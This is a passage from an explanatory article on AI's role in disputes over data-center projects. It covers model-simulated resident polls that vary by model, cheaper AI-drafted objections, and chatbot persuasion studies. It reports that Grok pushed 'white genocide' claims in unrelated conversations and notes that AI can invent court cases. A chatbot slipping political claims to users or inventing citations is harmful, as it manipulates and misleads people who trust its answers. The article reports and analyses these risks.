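The simulation produced much the same worries as real polls, mainly water and electricity bills, but was much worse at estimating how many people objected. Wu and colleagues note that Heatmap did not offer a neutral answer, which explains part of the gap. But in 2026 polls by Annenberg and Public First that let people take neither side, about a quarter did, compared with more than half of the simulated Texans. Those polls were national and came later, so they aren't an exact check, but the simulation's figure of 2% opposition is hard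 to believe.

The answers also depended on which model played the residents. For Taylor County, 91% of the imaginary residents expected the project to help the economy when Alibaba's Qwen played them, compared with 20% when OpenAI's GPT-5 played the same residents. A developer could choose the model that gave the answers most favorable to the project.

Wu and colleagues describe a way to correct the results with a small survey of real residents, but had no money to carry it out. Even a corrected simulation could quickly go out of date, because a model learns from text written before its training ended. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to a nearby data center rose from 42% to 75% within a year.

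Simulated polling could still help a developer compare sites or prepare for likely questions. But it is a poor substitute for asking people, both because it makes errors and because it gives residents no notice of the project. Residents who answer a real survey at least learn that somebody is considering a data center and can warn their neighbors.

### Who gains most

Cheaper writing helps volunteers more than it helps a large company, relative to their resources. Suppose a detailed objection takes a lawyer 25 hours at $400 an hour, or $10,000. If a chatbot produces a draft that the lawyer can check in three hours, the cost falls to $1,200. A neighborhood group that could not afford $10,000 may be able to afford that, while the $8,800 saving is negligible for the developer of a billion-dollar campus.

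AI helps companies more than volunteers when it is combined with resources that volunteers lack. CiviClick could contact half a million people because it already had them in a database. A company can also pay experts to remove false claims from its material before releasing it. A volunteer group without such experts may be discredited if one member submits a court case that AI invented.

A more worrying advantage is that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all need data centers, also control chatbots. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which showed that a widely used model can suddenly start pushing a political claim. But Grok's behavior was obvious within hours. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, even restrained persuasion made users rate the chatbot as more biased and left them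 less willing to recommend it. Outsiders can also look for bias by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers.

Neither companies nor their opponents need the best models to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A campaign group with some technical help could do the same, though it would still have to get people to talk to the model.

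Opponents could also benefit from the time planners need to answer their objections. If each substantive objection takes a planner three hours, 40 objections take three weeks of full-time work and 400 take 30 weeks. West German reactor permits slowed in the 1970s for much the same reason. Planners can also use AI to draft their answers, but somebody has to check those drafts, and a court may overturn a permit if the answers are wrong.

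Councils may react to automated campaigns by shortening comment periods or counting only residents who turn up in person. Either change would weaken such campaigns on both sides. Requiring attendance would also exclude people who work in the evening or care for children, and would favor whichever side can bring more people to a meeting.
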